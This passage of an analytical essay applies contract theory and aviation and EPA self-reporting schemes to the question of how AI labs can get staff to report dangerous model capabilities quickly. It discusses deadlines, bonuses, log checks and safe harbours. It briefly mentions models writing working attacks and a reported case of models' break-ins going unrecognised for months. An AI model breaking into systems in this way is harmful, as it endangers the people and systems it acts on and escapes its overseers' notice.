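Proposition 3 describes the path. Suppose the lab makes the silent terms at date *t* slightly better. It benefits by *F*0′(*x*(*t*)) if the team has not yet made the discovery. But it also has to improve the reward of every team that reported before *t*, since those teams could have stayed silent and enjoyed the better terms. The best path balances these effects at every date. If *F*0 and *G* are smooth enough, the speed of the decline is

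(hazard rate) × (*F*0′(*x*) − *F*1′(*X*)) ÷ (curvature of *F*0).

The terms should fall quickly when the hazard rate, the chance of a discovery in the next moment given that none has happened yet, is high, and slowly when *F*0 bends sharply. For a lab, that might mean lowering the terms more steeply during the first weeks of heavy internal use.

Curello and Sinander solve one case completely in Example 2 of their paper. Both frontiers are parabolas, *Fj*(*u*) = *aj*(*uj* − *u*/2)*u* + *bj*, and discoveries arrive at a constant rate *λ*. The best silent terms are *x*(*t*) = *u*\* + (*u*0 − *u*\*)e^(−*λkt*), where *k* equals √(*a*1/*a*0) − 1 if the discovery and discount rates are the same. For example, if *u*0 = 1, *u*1 = 0.4, *a*0 = 1, *a*1 = 4 and both rates are 0.1 a week, then *u*\* = 0.2 and *k* = 1.

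| Week | Terms for a team that has not reported | Value of reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

A team that discovers something in week 5 and reports it in week 10 gains 0.23 from five more weeks of silence and 0.21 from the discounted reward. The total is 0.44, the same as it would gain by reporting immediately.

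A lab may not need this much precision. Curello and Sinander show that if *F*0 never rises more than a small amount *ε* above the straight line joining its values at *u*\* and *u*0, the principal loses at most *ε* by using the best single deadline. In the example with parabolas, *ε* is 0.08, while full access adds 0.5 to the lab's value before a report. A few published steps would probably give much of the benefit of a smooth curve, and staff could remember them.

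Governments already run both kinds of schedule for unemployment benefits. An unemployed person may put off starting work after receiving a job offer that the state can't see. In January 2021, Germany paid 60 per cent of a worker's previous net salary until a deadline and €446 a month after it. Italy reduced its benefit by 3 per cent a month from the fourth month. Curello and Sinander also note that Germany and France set later deadlines for workers over about 50 and extended everyone's deadline by three months in the 2020 recession, broadly as the theory recommends for people who are likely to take longer to find a job. These schemes show that an organisation can run a calendar schedule on a large scale, but they are not evidence that one would work in a lab, where the same people must keep working together afterwards.

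### Does it matter that the discovery is bad news?

In the paper, the discovery benefits the principal because a new technology becomes available and the old one still works, so *F*1 is never below *F*0. By contrast, a lab that learns that its model can help build a biological weapon may be much worse off. The best schedule is still the same if the loss does not depend on what the lab does next.

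Suppose the lab loses a fixed amount *L* a week from the time of the discovery. In every incentive-compatible schedule the finder reports at once, so the lab's expected value falls by *L* × **E**[e^(−*rτ*)]. This amount depends on when discoveries happen, not on the schedule. In the research team example, a loss of 10 a week lowers every figure in the table of deadlines by 5. The best deadline then gives the lab −2.875 and an immediate one gives −3.00, so the ranking of the deadlines does not change. The slopes of *F*1 also stay the same, so *u*1 and *u*\* do not change.

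At one point, Curello and Sinander do use the assumption that *F*1 is at least as high as *F*0, to conclude that the principal will always choose the new technology after a report. Similarly, the lab can't avoid the loss by ignoring the report, because the model is dangerous whether or not anyone responds.

Many losses grow the longer access stays open. If leaving a dangerous model fully open adds *h* a week to the lab's losses, the best deadline *T* satisfies *G*(*T*) = *v*0/(*v*1 + *h*). With *h* = 4, the deadline falls from 2.9 weeks to 1.3. The calculation leaves out the harm done while a finder keeps quiet, because in theory no finder keeps quiet. If some staff ignored the incentives, the lab would have to count that harm too.

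The reward in the example is also odd, because a team that reports in the first week keeps some open access to a model that the lab now knows is dangerous. A real lab would presumably prefer to reward the team with money or with computing time for different work. The theory allows for this. Curello and Sinander show that the principal should never pay the agent before a report, and should pay afterwards only if money is a cheaper reward than better terms.

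Money is a cheaper way for the lab to reward the research team than open access. Suppose one unit of benefit to the team costs the lab one unit in money but three through open access. *F*1 then becomes 4 − *u*, and the lower cost of rewards lets the lab wait longer for a report. The best deadline moves to the date when *G*(*T*) = 1/2, or 6.9 weeks. A report on the first day is worth 0.50 instead of 0.25, and the lab's expected value rises from 2.125 to 2.25.

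### What could make the schedule fail?

Curello and Sinander assume that the agent can't use the new technology without the principal's knowledge. That is reasonable for a job, because tax records show who is working. It is less reasonable for a model that is unexpectedly good at finding software flaws, since the finder could sell the flaws or quietly use the model's skill to speed up their own project. If secret use is worth 0.1 to the finder for as long as they stay silent, even after the deadline, every reward has to rise by 0.1. A first-day report must then be worth 0.35, and a report after the deadline must be worth 0.1 instead of nothing. A deadline that cuts off the finder's access to the model also ends most kinds of secret use, which is a reason to make access the thing that worsens.

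The schedule works only if the lab keeps its commitment, and the lab will want to break it in two situations. One is after a first-day report, when the lab owes the team terms worth 0.25 but would gain 0.75 a week by restricting the model completely and giving the team nothing. A team that expects this will not report while it still has access to lose.

The lab is also tempted to relent after the deadline. If the schedule has worked, every team that found something has already reported, so the lab is punishing teams that it knows have found nothing. Restoring their access would be worth 1 a week per team. But if teams expect an extension, they lose the incentive to report before the deadline. If a team in week 1 believes that the lab will extend the 2.9-week deadline by three weeks, silence is worth 0.39 to the team, while the published reward for reporting is still 0.17. AI launch dates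 slip often enough that staff might well doubt any deadline that hurts the lab.

There is no conflict if *u*1 is at least as high as *u*0, because the finder does not lose from the lab's preferred response. According to Remark 1 in the paper, the principal (here, the lab) can then do what it likes best before and after the report, and the agent (the finder) will disclose at once. A deadline would only make silent teams worse off. This applies to researchers who delay because they have doubts or don't know whom to tell, and to safety researchers who want the model restricted more than the lab does.

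The results still hold when the principal is uncertain how valuable the discovery will turn out to be, as long as the agent has no private information about its value, but a finder often will have some. Someone who has spent a night watching a model break into test systems can guess better than the lab whether the response will be a short pause or the end of the project. A finder who expects the project to end would need a larger reward than the schedule offers.

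In the theory, the agent makes a single breakthrough, and its terms are then settled. But a model can have several dangerous capabilities, and a team whose reward was fixed after its first report has no incentive under this schedule to make another. A lab might have to restart the schedule after each report, although the theory does not cover that case.

The finder's right to resign is a smaller problem. Curello and Sinander show that their results still hold if the agent can leave at any time, as long as the principal wants the agent to stay. The worst terms on the schedule then have to be at least as good as leaving. For a researcher with offers from rival labs, the difference between the best and worst terms may therefore have to be small.

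According to Curello and Sinander, their results about the schedule still hold when the timing of the discovery depends on effort that the lab can't observe. The theory requires that the finder can prove the discovery, or that the lab can quickly see from its own results whether a report is true. False reports that the lab can't check this way, and records that reveal only part of the truth, need separate models.

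### What the schedule costs teams that found nothing

The lab can't distinguish a team that is hiding something from a team with nothing to report, so the terms worsen for both. In the research team example, 75 per cent of teams reach the deadline having found nothing. They lose all access to the model, and the lab loses their work for the ten more weeks that pass, on average, before they find anything. With the parabolas, the worst terms are milder, at 0.2, but terms still worsen towards that level for teams with nothing to report.

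Curello and Sinander call this surplus destruction, meaning that both sides are worse off than they need to be. It happens because the schedule works by making silence unattractive to a team with something to hide, and anything that softens the deadline for innocent teams also makes hiding more attractive.

The example probably understates the problem, because it assumes that every team will eventually discover a dangerous capability, and most presumably never will. If only a share *p* of teams would ever do so, the formula for the best deadline still holds, but *G*(*T*) can never rise above *p*. If *p* is below *v*0/*v*1, which is 25 per cent in the example, moving the deadline later always helps the lab, so it should not set one. It would then have to let a reporting team keep full access, which defeats the purpose of the report.

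The answer changes if the danger is severe enough that leaving a dangerous model open costs an extra 96 a week. A deadline is then worthwhile whenever *p* is above 1 per cent. At *p* = 2 per cent, the deadline should be set at 6.9 weeks, and about 99 per cent of the teams that reach it will have found nothing.

When discoveries are rare, a lab that can pay finders money has a better option than a deadline. If one unit of money is worth one unit of access, a deadline helps only when more than half of all teams would eventually find something. Below that share, the lab does best to leave the terms unchanged and compensate finders in full whenever they report. Unlike a flat bonus, full compensation covers everything the finder loses from the lab's response, so the finder gains nothing by waiting. Each payment is large, but the lab rarely has to make one, whereas a deadline imposes a loss on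 nearly every team.

The threshold depends on how well money replaces what the finder gives up. If a unit of money is worth only half as much to the finder as a unit of access, a deadline becomes worthwhile once a third of teams would find something. Someone who wanted to finish a particular experiment or be there for a launch may value the money even less. Generous compensation also gives people a reason to report capabilities that don't exist.

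## What changes when reports can be false, effort is hidden or records reveal part of the truth?

Curello and Sinander's graduated deadline suits a finder who comes across a capability and can prove it. Many finders are in a different position. A red-teamer has to search hard before finding anything to report, and some claims take a lab weeks to check. Logs may show roughly when a discovery happened, and a colleague may know about it too. Economists have modelled all of these situations, but with drug developers, contractors and business partners in mind, so everything below about labs is an inference.

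### Hidden effort

Suppose a lab asks a red-teamer to test whether a model can break into a well-defended system. The lab can recognise a working attack, but it can't see how hard the red-teamer is trying. Along the way the red-teamer may get a hint that an attack is possible, such as a crash in the right place, and can keep quiet about it.

Li (2026), in *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings*, analyses a similar problem. An agent works on a project of unknown quality, either high or low, and secretly decides in each period whether to work. Work may produce a success, which everyone can see and which ends the project. If the quality is high, work may also produce a finding that only the agent sees. The finding earns nothing by itself, but it proves to the agent that the quality is high. An agent who keeps working without a success or a finding becomes more pessimistic about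 the project's quality.

In Li's example, each period of work costs the agent 1 unit, and the project has a 3/4 chance of being high quality at the start. The chance of success in each period is 1/2 if the quality is high and 1/10 if it is low. A high-quality project also has a 1/10 chance of producing the finding in each period. An agent who has the finding expects a 1/2 chance of success, so a bonus of 2 is enough to cover the cost of working. After two periods with neither success nor the finding, an agent puts the chance of success at 27 per cent and needs a bonus of 3.68.

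If the principal could see the finding, it would offer 3.68 for a success in the first three periods and cut the bonus to 2 as soon as the finding arrived. That contract fails when only the agent sees the finding. An agent who makes the finding in period 1 and reports it only breaks even from then on. An agent who keeps quiet gains ½ × 3.68 − 1 = 0.84 in period 2 and, if there is still no success, the same again in period 3, for an expected total of about 1.26.

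Li reaches the best contract in three steps.

| Contract | Bonus without a report, periods 1 to 3 | Bonus after a report in period 1, from period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: the principal sees the finding | 3.68, 3.68, 3.68 | 2 throughout |
| Step 1: make reporting as good as silence | 3.68, 3.68, 3.68 | 3.60, 3.50, 2.71, then 2 |
| Step 2: ignore reports | 3.68, 3.68, 3.68 | 3.68, 3.68, then 2 |
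| Step 3: trim the early bonuses | 3.57, 3.61, 3.68 | 3.61, 3.68, then 2 |

Step 1 raises the bonuses after a report until reporting is also worth 1.26. Step 2 replaces the separate schedules with a single one, which costs the principal no more. Step 3 lowers the first bonuses a little. It can do so because a finding is now valuable to the agent, who can then work for generous bonuses while knowing that the project is good, and the hope of an early finding is itself a reason to work. Under the final schedule a finding is worth 1.23 in period 1, 0.84 in period 2 and nothing in period 3, so the bonus has to rise as this extra motive fades.

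Li proves that any such project has an optimal contract that pays for success according to its date and ignores reports. The only reason to tie pay to reports would be to pay informed agents less, and they would respond by concealing what they know. The contract remains optimal when the agent can prove the finding, since proof prevents fabrication but not concealment. Li compares this with the US National Institutes of Health, which uses progress reports to decide whether a project continues but generally sets yearly amounts in advance.

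A lab that follows this logic would announce a red-teamer's bonus and computing budget in advance, and would not cut them if an early hint made the rest of the job look easy. But Li's principal has no urgent use for the finding, because an informed agent carries on working. The agent gains nothing by reporting under the final schedule, so even a slight inconvenience would keep them quiet. A lab does need the hint, since it may justify restricting access weeks before anyone has a working attack. It could pay a small sum for each hint, although Li points out that a lump sum for reporting makes it more tempting to fake a finding.

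Li also examines findings that are bad news for the project. The agent has no reason to conceal such a finding if further work would then be wasteful and silence is otherwise a good sign. Li's agent is willing to stop because success has become unlikely, but a model with a dangerous capability may still succeed commercially if nobody mentions the danger, so the result offers labs only limited reassurance.

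### Rewards that rise over time

The rising bonuses in Li's example cause no problem when everyone can see a success. If only the agent can see it, an agent who succeeds in period 1 can wait until period 3 to report it and collect 3.68 instead of 3.57. Li's extension to private successes assumes that the agent does not discount the future, and under that assumption the bonus must never rise.

One of two bonus schedules is then best for a research stage of a given length. The principal can pay 3.68 in all three periods and 2 afterwards, or it can pay the same bonus in every period, set just high enough to keep an agent without news working in period 3. In this example the constant bonus is about 3.56, and it is the better choice because findings come no faster than successes do in a low-quality project.

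A lab could create the same problem by accident. If it keeps raising an unclaimed reward for finding a dangerous capability, someone who already has a result has an incentive to wait for the next increase. A bonus based on what a researcher produces in the last quarter of the year has a similar effect.

Researchers in other fields sometimes delay publishing their results. Li cites a 1997 survey in which 19.8 per cent of life-science faculty said they had delayed publication by more than six months at least once in the previous three years. The figure does not show that bonuses caused the delays.

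### Progress that nobody can verify

A lab can often confirm a dangerous capability by rerunning the test, but a team's claim that it is halfway to a reliable safeguard is harder to check. *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress* (Green and Taylor, 2016) studies claims like this and cites a 2006 survey in which 86 per cent of software practitioners had come across false reports, most often about estimates and project status.

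In one model, a principal funds an agent to work on a project that needs two breakthroughs. Only the agent sees the first, and the agent cannot prove it happened, while everyone sees the second. The agent can also secretly divert funding for private benefit. If funding simply ends on a fixed date, an agent who still lacks the first breakthrough will at some point give up and divert whatever money is left. The principal would like to stop funding agents who have reported no progress by then, but if it did, agents who had made no progress would falsely report some.

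In Green and Taylor's solution, the principal guarantees funding until a soft deadline and requires no reports before then. At the deadline, the principal asks whether the agent has made the first breakthrough. If the agent says yes, they get a fairly short, fixed time to finish. Otherwise, they go on probation, during which the project may end at any moment, with a constant rate of termination. If the agent reports progress before the project ends, they get the same fixed time to finish.

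Suppose an agent who reports progress gets four more weeks of funding. If admitting to no progress ended the project at once, an agent who had made none would lie to get the four weeks. If the admission instead leads to probation, which ends projects at random at a rate of one quarter per week, an honest agent can also expect four more weeks on average, and may still make the breakthrough. An agent who has made progress prefers the four certain weeks, because probation might end the project before it is finished.

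A graduated deadline can use known dates because it only has to discourage silence. In Green and Taylor's model, the agent wants to claim something that may not exist, so the cut-off has to be random to remove the incentive to lie. The principal also benefits from making reports slightly burdensome, for instance through paperwork. A lab could reasonably require paperwork when a team claims that its safeguard works. Requiring it to raise an alarm would be a mistake, because the main risk there is that people say nothing.

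Who writes the reporting rules also matters. In *Setting Interim Deadlines to Persuade* (Senkov, 2022), the agent chooses them. If the project already looks attractive to the investor, the agent promises only to announce completion. The agent offers to reveal a missed milestone on a set date only when the investor would otherwise refuse to start. By analogy, a team with a very promising model has little reason to volunteer a date for reporting bad news, so the lab should set that date.

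### Hidden setbacks

A dangerous capability discovered shortly before a launch is a setback that a team may prefer to report later. In *Setbacks, Shutdowns, and Overruns* (Feng, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), a contractor can hide wasted time by inventing setbacks or delaying reports of real ones. The sponsor's best contract has a soft deadline and a bonus for early delivery. If a setback comes too late for the contractor to finish on time, the sponsor randomly either cancels the project or extends it just long enough to finish.

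In their 2021 draft, Feng and colleagues show that the contract must be designed around the risk of delayed reports, because a contractor with no reason to delay reporting a real setback also has no reason to invent one. Suppose a project needs ten uninterrupted weeks and a setback occurs with four weeks left. The contractor could hide it and waste those four weeks. If the contractor values remaining time in proportion to its length, a 40 per cent chance of a ten-week extension is worth the same, so the contractor loses nothing by reporting the setback. A guaranteed extension would reward setbacks, and certain cancellation would encourage the contractor to hide them.

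The sponsor is tempted to break this contract, because after a setback it would always rather extend the project than cancel it. Feng and colleagues find that a sponsor that can't commit to cancelling at random should allow more time at the start. A lab that knows it will not cancel a major launch could likewise build several spare weeks into the schedule, to make a late discovery less likely to conflict with the launch date.

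A contractor who hides a setback eventually fails to deliver a working product, and the sponsor finds out. But a team that hides a dangerous capability can still deliver a model that works extremely well. Because the launch doesn't reveal the capability, the lab has to look for it in some other way.

### What logs can reveal about a discovery date

In the earlier example, a researcher saw a model write a working attack on 2 March and reported it on 23 March. The lab may have several records that narrow down the discovery date. The viewing record in the table is an added assumption.

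| Record | Entry | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Access record | The team gets the model on 24 February | The researcher did not discover it earlier |
| Session log | The model writes a working attack on 2 March | The researcher could have noticed from then on |
| Viewing record | The researcher reopens the transcript on 9 March | The researcher probably thought it was interesting by then |
| Report | The lab receives it on 23 March | The researcher knew by then |

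Access records alone narrow the time of discovery to a 27-day window, and the session log shortens it to 21 days. The viewing record makes a discovery in the last two weeks less likely but does not rule it out, because people reopen transcripts for many reasons.

*Designing Deadlines* (Madsen, 2022) examines how a firm should use this kind of partial evidence. The firm relies on an expert who knows more than it does about the state of a project and benefits from prolonging it. Without other evidence, the best contract combines a deadline with payments that shrink as the deadline approaches. When the firm can also learn from the project's output, the deadline starts hard and softens as performance declines, so output has more influence on when the project ends. Like Curello and Sinander's agent, Madsen's expert prefers the status quo to what follows a report, so this model is closer to the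 lab's problem than Li's or Green and Taylor's.

A lab could apply the idea by using its logs to adjust the deadline. In the earlier example of a research team, the deadline fell after 2.9 weeks, and 75 per cent of teams reached it without finding anything. Suppose the lab scans the transcripts of each team that has reported nothing by that date, and gives teams that pass four more weeks of full access. Suppose also that the scan passes 90 per cent of teams that have found nothing and 20 per cent of those that are hiding something.

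Four more weeks are worth 1 − e^(−0.4) = 0.33 to a team on that date. A team with nothing to report gains 0.30 on average, and about two thirds of all teams keep their access. A team that is hiding something gains 0.07 on average, so the value of a first-day report has to rise from 0.25 to 0.30. This looks worthwhile if the scan is that accurate, but a team that knows how the scan works may learn to keep its most interesting sessions out of the log.

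Punishing people based on logs is harder. Xia (2025), in *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States*, asks which records are best for motivating an expert when the principal can't base payments on the truth itself. If both the truth and the record can take only two values, a record is better when the likelihood ratios of its two results are further apart. In practice, a mark against a researcher should be much more likely if they hid something than if they didn't.

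Suppose the lab looks for people who reopened an alarming transcript within a day but reported nothing that week. This flags 60 per cent of researchers who are hiding a discovery and 10 per cent of those who are not. If everyone flagged receives a penalty of 6 units, the average penalty is 3.6 for researchers who are hiding a discovery and 0.6 for the others. The difference of 3 units exactly cancels the value of waiting a week in the earlier worked example. If only 2 per cent of innocent researchers were flagged, a penalty of 5.2 would be enough, and their average penalty would fall to 0.1.

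But if only 1 researcher in 100 is hiding anything, about 94 per cent of the people flagged in the first case and 77 per cent in the second are innocent. The check could also discourage useful behaviour, because a researcher who reopens a transcript may be taking proper care before raising an alarm. To avoid singling out people who come forward, the lab would have to check a sample of everyone's sessions. I think a flag should lead to a conversation rather than a penalty.

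### When several people may know

Colleagues who search together can delay for reasons unrelated to fear of the lab's response. *Delay and Deadlines* (Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn, 2014) models two partners who work separately towards breakthroughs in a joint project. Each knows only about their own success, and either can end the search at any time by putting the project into effect. A second breakthrough adds less than the first.

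When the deadline is far away, both partners work slowly because each hopes the other will make the effort, and a partner who succeeds says so at once. Closer to the deadline, a partner who has not succeeded works harder, and one who has succeeded stays silent because the news would make the other stop working.

Let *α* be the value of a second breakthrough to each partner and *δ* the loss from a week's delay. Suppose an unsuccessful partner wants to keep working only if the chance that the other has also found nothing is at least *φ*. If the deadline is far enough away, neither partner reveals a success during the last (1 − *φ*)·*α*/*δ* weeks before it. For example, if *α* = 10, *δ* = 1 and *φ* = 0.6, this silence lasts four weeks.

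Similarly, a member of a red team that has to submit a final report might keep quiet about a working attack so that the others go on looking. The lab can remove this motive by having a first finding trigger restrictions on access without ending the search or cutting the red team's budget. *Projects with uncertain requirements and deadlines* (Külpmann, 2025) finds that teams facing a deadline both free-ride and put off work until the last minute. Frequent interim reports would help with this.

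Campbell and colleagues find that partners who set their deadline well are better off when successes are private, because the chance to benefit from a secret makes each of them work harder. Their calculation does not include harm to the public, so it is not a good argument for letting red-teamers keep their findings to themselves.

### Should the lab reward the first reporter?

A prize for the first report can get witnesses to report sooner when they would all otherwise wait. Suppose two researchers know about the same capability, each gains 3 units from a week's delay, and both plan to report next week. If the lab pays a prize *R* to whoever reports first, waiting is worth 3 + *R*/2 to each of them and reporting today is worth *R*. Any prize above 6 makes reporting today the better choice. With five witnesses, waiting is worth 3 + *R*/5, so a prize above 3.75 is enough. Extra witnesses therefore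 reduce the prize needed, whereas in the volunteer's dilemma they made silence more likely.

The prize is no better than a flat reward for a finder who is sure that nobody else knows. It therefore can't replace a graduated deadline or full compensation in that case, which is the one those schemes are meant for. With a prize of 10, a finder who would otherwise wait a week reports today only if the chance of a colleague reporting first is above 30 per cent.

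A race also encourages premature reports, some of which are worth having. In the earlier example, a week's delay costs the public 50 units if the capability is real. Suppose a false alarm costs the lab 5 units to investigate, and a week of private checking would identify every false alarm. Reporting immediately is still better overall if the capability has more than about a 9 per cent chance of being real. But if the lab pays for confirmed reports and false alarms cost the reporter nothing, people will also send in results with a 1 per cent chance of being real. Asking for the prompt and the model's output would filter out some of these without much delay.

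Rivalry between colleagues may be a bigger drawback. Li cites research in which scientists left critical details out of papers and talks so that competitors couldn't repeat their work. A researcher who might lose a prize to a colleague has a similar reason to keep an odd result private until it is ready to report, even though that colleague might have recognised the danger immediately. The lab could reduce the problem by sharing the prize among everyone who contributed to a confirmed finding, including a colleague who only helped to interpret it. Each share would then have to be large enough that researchers still don't gain by waiting.

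## What have other industries learned about getting staff to report?

The United States has invited aviation staff to report safety problems, including their own mistakes, since 1975. It now has two schemes for aviation and another for companies that break environmental law. Each offers a safe harbour, meaning lighter punishment, or none, for those who report within stated conditions. Regulators have also had to decide for each scheme when a problem counts as discovered, and labs face the same difficulty when staff find a dangerous capability. Nobody designed these schemes for AI labs, so every comparison with labs below is an inference.

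### Airline staff who report their own mistakes

Under the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), pilots, mechanics, flight attendants, dispatchers and ramp workers can report safety problems to their employer and to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. An airline or repair station joins voluntarily by signing an agreement with the FAA, often together with a union. A contractor's staff can take part only if their contract binds them to the programme's terms.

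The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), the current guidance, gives the decision on each report to a committee with one member from management, one from the employees' union or group, and one FAA inspector. The members must reach a decision they can all accept, even if it is no one's first choice. If they can't agree on a report about an apparent violation, the FAA member decides.

Once the committee accepts a report, the FAA takes no action against the person who sent it, and the employer can't use the report to discipline them. The committee may ask for retraining or counselling, which should not appear in the person's training record or personnel file. Anyone who fails to complete the retraining or counselling loses the protection.

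The committee excludes reports of reckless or intentional violations, events outside work, and anything involving crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification. If a report involves crime, drugs, alcohol or falsification, the FAA can use all of it as evidence. For other excluded reports, the FAA can use only basic facts, such as the flight number and the apparent violation, to start its own investigation. Someone who wrongly believes that their mistake qualifies therefore risks less than someone who lies.

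Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP)* (2002), employees had to report within a period set by each agreement, such as 24 hours from the end of the working day of the event. If a report came later, the committee considered whether the employee knew, or should have known, about the possible violation during that period. If the employee could not have known, they had 24 hours to report after becoming aware of it. The 2020 guidance dropped the strict limit, and the committee now considers how late a report is but can accept a late one if that is best for safety.

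Both versions make an exception for "sole-source" reports, where all of FAA's evidence about the event comes from the programme itself. Lateness does not disqualify such a report. FAA gives up the power to punish delay in these cases, and in return it hears about events that would otherwise stay hidden.

Under this rule, a pilot who is sure that nobody else noticed a mistake has no deadline, but a controller or colleague may already have reported it. The finder in the earlier worked example gains 3 units by waiting a week. Suppose protection is worth 50 units and is lost if other evidence reaches the FAA first. Waiting is then worthwhile only if the chance of that happening within the week is below 6 per cent.

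If a report names another employee who has not reported, the committee can invite that person to submit their own. The 2002 version gave them 24 hours from the invitation. Everyone can verify that start date, unlike the date of a private discovery. A lab could do the same after a first report by asking everyone else who had access to the model whether they had seen anything similar and giving them a day to answer.

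A prompt report is not necessarily useful. In January 2006 a contract mechanic in El Paso died while looking for an oil leak as two pilots ran the engine. According to the Office of Inspector General's *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits* (2009), the pilots asked within 24 hours for the programme to cover the accident, and an FAA inspector later complained that it had been accepted. The pilots had strong reasons to report quickly, but FAA probably gained little from their speed, because the authorities would soon have learned of a death at work anyway.

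### A recipient that cannot punish

The older scheme is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, or ASRS. Anyone can report to it, including pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and members of the public. The reports go to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone in aviation. NASA deletes whatever could identify the people involved and passes safety information to the FAA and others.

Each form has a strip with the reporter's name, which NASA can use to contact them with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the time and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) states that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management. This confidentiality doesn't cover reports about crimes and accidents, which NASA forwards to the authorities with the names attached.

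The receipt matters if FAA learns of a violation from some other source. FAA may still find that the person broke a rule, but it will impose no fine and no suspension if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal a lack of qualification or competence.
- FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
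- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or within 10 days of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

Martin, a lawyer who advises members of a pilots' association, explains that the FAA formalised the alternative starting date in the last condition in an earlier version of the policy, from 2011. He tells pilots to file a report even if they learn of a possible problem more than 10 days after the event. But a NASA summary mentions only a limit of 10 days from the event. A pilot who read that summary and discovered a mistake on day 15 could reasonably conclude that it was too late to report. A lab could lose reports in the same way if its handbook and training slides describe the deadline differently.

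Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting in nine safety-critical industries, including nuclear power, rail and healthcare. They regard the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs, as the gold standard for a voluntary scheme run by someone other than the regulator, and they attribute people's trust in it to NASA's lack of authority over airlines. They also argue that learning from incidents and holding people accountable usually require opposite designs, because people won't volunteer information to a body they expect to fine them. Few schemes do both well, so an industry that wants both may need two separate schemes.

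ASAP looks like a partial counterexample, since an FAA inspector sits on the committee that reads the reports. Its rules set in advance what the inspector may do with them. In a lab, NASA's role would go to someone who can pass on a finding but has no say over the finder's pay, promotion or project. A panel modeled on ASAP would include the people who run the launch, so it would need much firmer promises about how they may use the reports.

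### Companies that report themselves

Under its Audit Policy, set out in *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can reduce a company's penalty for breaking environmental law if the company reports the violation within 21 days of finding it. The penalty has one part for the seriousness of the violation and another that recovers what the company gained from it. EPA waives all of the seriousness part if the company meets nine conditions. It waives 75 per cent of that part if the company found the violation by chance, rather than through an audit or compliance system, but meets the other eight conditions. EPA can still recover the gain in both cases.

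The company must have looked for the violation voluntarily, so one found through legally required monitoring doesn't qualify for a reduced penalty. The company must also report the violation before EPA or anyone else is likely to expose it, correct it (normally within 60 days), prevent a recurrence and cooperate. EPA excludes repeat violations, breaches of earlier settlements, and violations that caused serious harm or may have posed an imminent and substantial danger. It generally won't recommend prosecuting a company that qualifies, but it may still recommend prosecuting individuals.

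Suppose a company saved $200,000 by postponing a repair and would face a further $1 million penalty for the seriousness of the violation. These figures are invented, and the costs below exclude the repair itself.

| What the company does | What it pays | Chance of detection above which reporting is cheaper than silence |
|---|---|---|
| Reports within 21 days after finding the violation in an audit | $200,000 | 17% |
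| Reports within 21 days after finding it by chance | $450,000 | 37.5% |
| Reports late and gets no reduction | $1.2 million | None: silence is cheaper unless detection is certain |
| Stays silent and EPA detects the violation | $1.2 million | |

The third row shows the danger of a hard deadline. After day 21, a company that expects no reduction has no financial reason to come forward. However, EPA may accept a late disclosure in exceptional cases, and EPA (2021) adds that disclosing after the deadline may help a company show good faith if the agency later takes action. In Curello and Sinander's schedule, by contrast, someone who has missed the deadline loses nothing by reporting afterwards.

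Under the policy, a company's 21 days start when "any officer, director, employee or agent" has a reasonable basis for believing that there may be a violation, even if that person hasn't told a manager. If a technician keeps quiet for 18 days, the company has three days left to investigate and file. If the technician reports the problem to the government instead, the company generally loses the reduction, because its own disclosure no longer counts as independent. The rule therefore gives management a financial reason to want staff to report quickly, without setting staff a deadline.

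Some environmental deadlines are much shorter because the danger is greater. A company must meet any legal reporting deadline shorter than 21 days, and it must report an unpermitted release of a hazardous substance immediately. Setting deadlines by severity works when staff have a list of hazardous substances. Staff who discover a dangerous AI capability usually have no comparable list, so a lab could set one short deadline for the first report and use severity-based deadlines only for the specialists who check it.

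### Four ways to date the same discovery

The researcher in the earlier example saw a model write a working attack on 2 March and reported it on 23 March. Suppose each scheme applied to that report and the researcher understood the danger on 2 March.

| Scheme | Time limit | What starts the clock | Last day to report | Consequence of missing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP, 2002 | Typically 24 hours | The end of the working day, or the moment of awareness if the employee could not have known earlier | 3 March | No protection, unless the report is sole-source |
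| ASAP, 2020 | None fixed | | None | The committee decides; lateness is irrelevant if the report is sole-source |
| ASRS | 10 days | The violation, or the date when the person knew or should have known of it | 12 March | No waiver of penalties, though the report stays confidential |
| EPA Audit Policy | 21 days | The day any employee has a reasonable basis for belief | 23 March | Usually no reduction |

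The same report is 20 days late under the first scheme and just in time under the last. These differences in deadlines matter less than how the schemes treat someone who claims to have understood the problem only yesterday. Under ASRS and the 2002 version of ASAP, the test is what the person should have known. EPA applies the standard of what a prudent person with the same information would have believed, regardless of what the individual thought at the time.

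Such a test depends on what information the finder had, which often leaves a record, rather than on what the finder was thinking. If the session log shows a working attack on the screen on 2 March, a careful security researcher would presumably have recognised it. Claims that the attack happened the night before, or that the researcher didn't notice what it was, then fail.

The test is weaker when the evidence is ambiguous. Environmental inspectors can compare a reading with permits and emission limits, but two prudent researchers might disagree about whether a model's surprisingly useful answer to a chemistry question indicates a dangerous capability. After an accident, a reviewer who knows the outcome will also tend to find the warning clearer than it was. A lab could help by publishing examples of observations that staff should report.

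People can also keep the reporting clock from starting by staying ignorant. Under an objective test, they can't use misunderstanding a transcript as an excuse, but EPA judges them on the information they had, so the clock doesn't start for someone who never opens the transcript. Anthropic's records of its models' break-ins went unrecognised from April to July 2026. If nobody had read them, it is hard to say which employee's clock would have started.

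EPA sensibly lets a company report that it "may have" broken the law without admitting a violation. If a company is in doubt, EPA recommends that it disclose and let the authorities decide. Each violation has its own 21-day deadline, which starts when there is a reasonable basis for suspecting it, so a long audit doesn't postpone every report. If a company finds a violation at one plant and has identical equipment at another, it should report the possible second violation along with the first. For a lab, this suggests reporting a capability found in one model together with a warning that closely related models may have it too, before anyone has tested them.

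### Do the safe harbours work?

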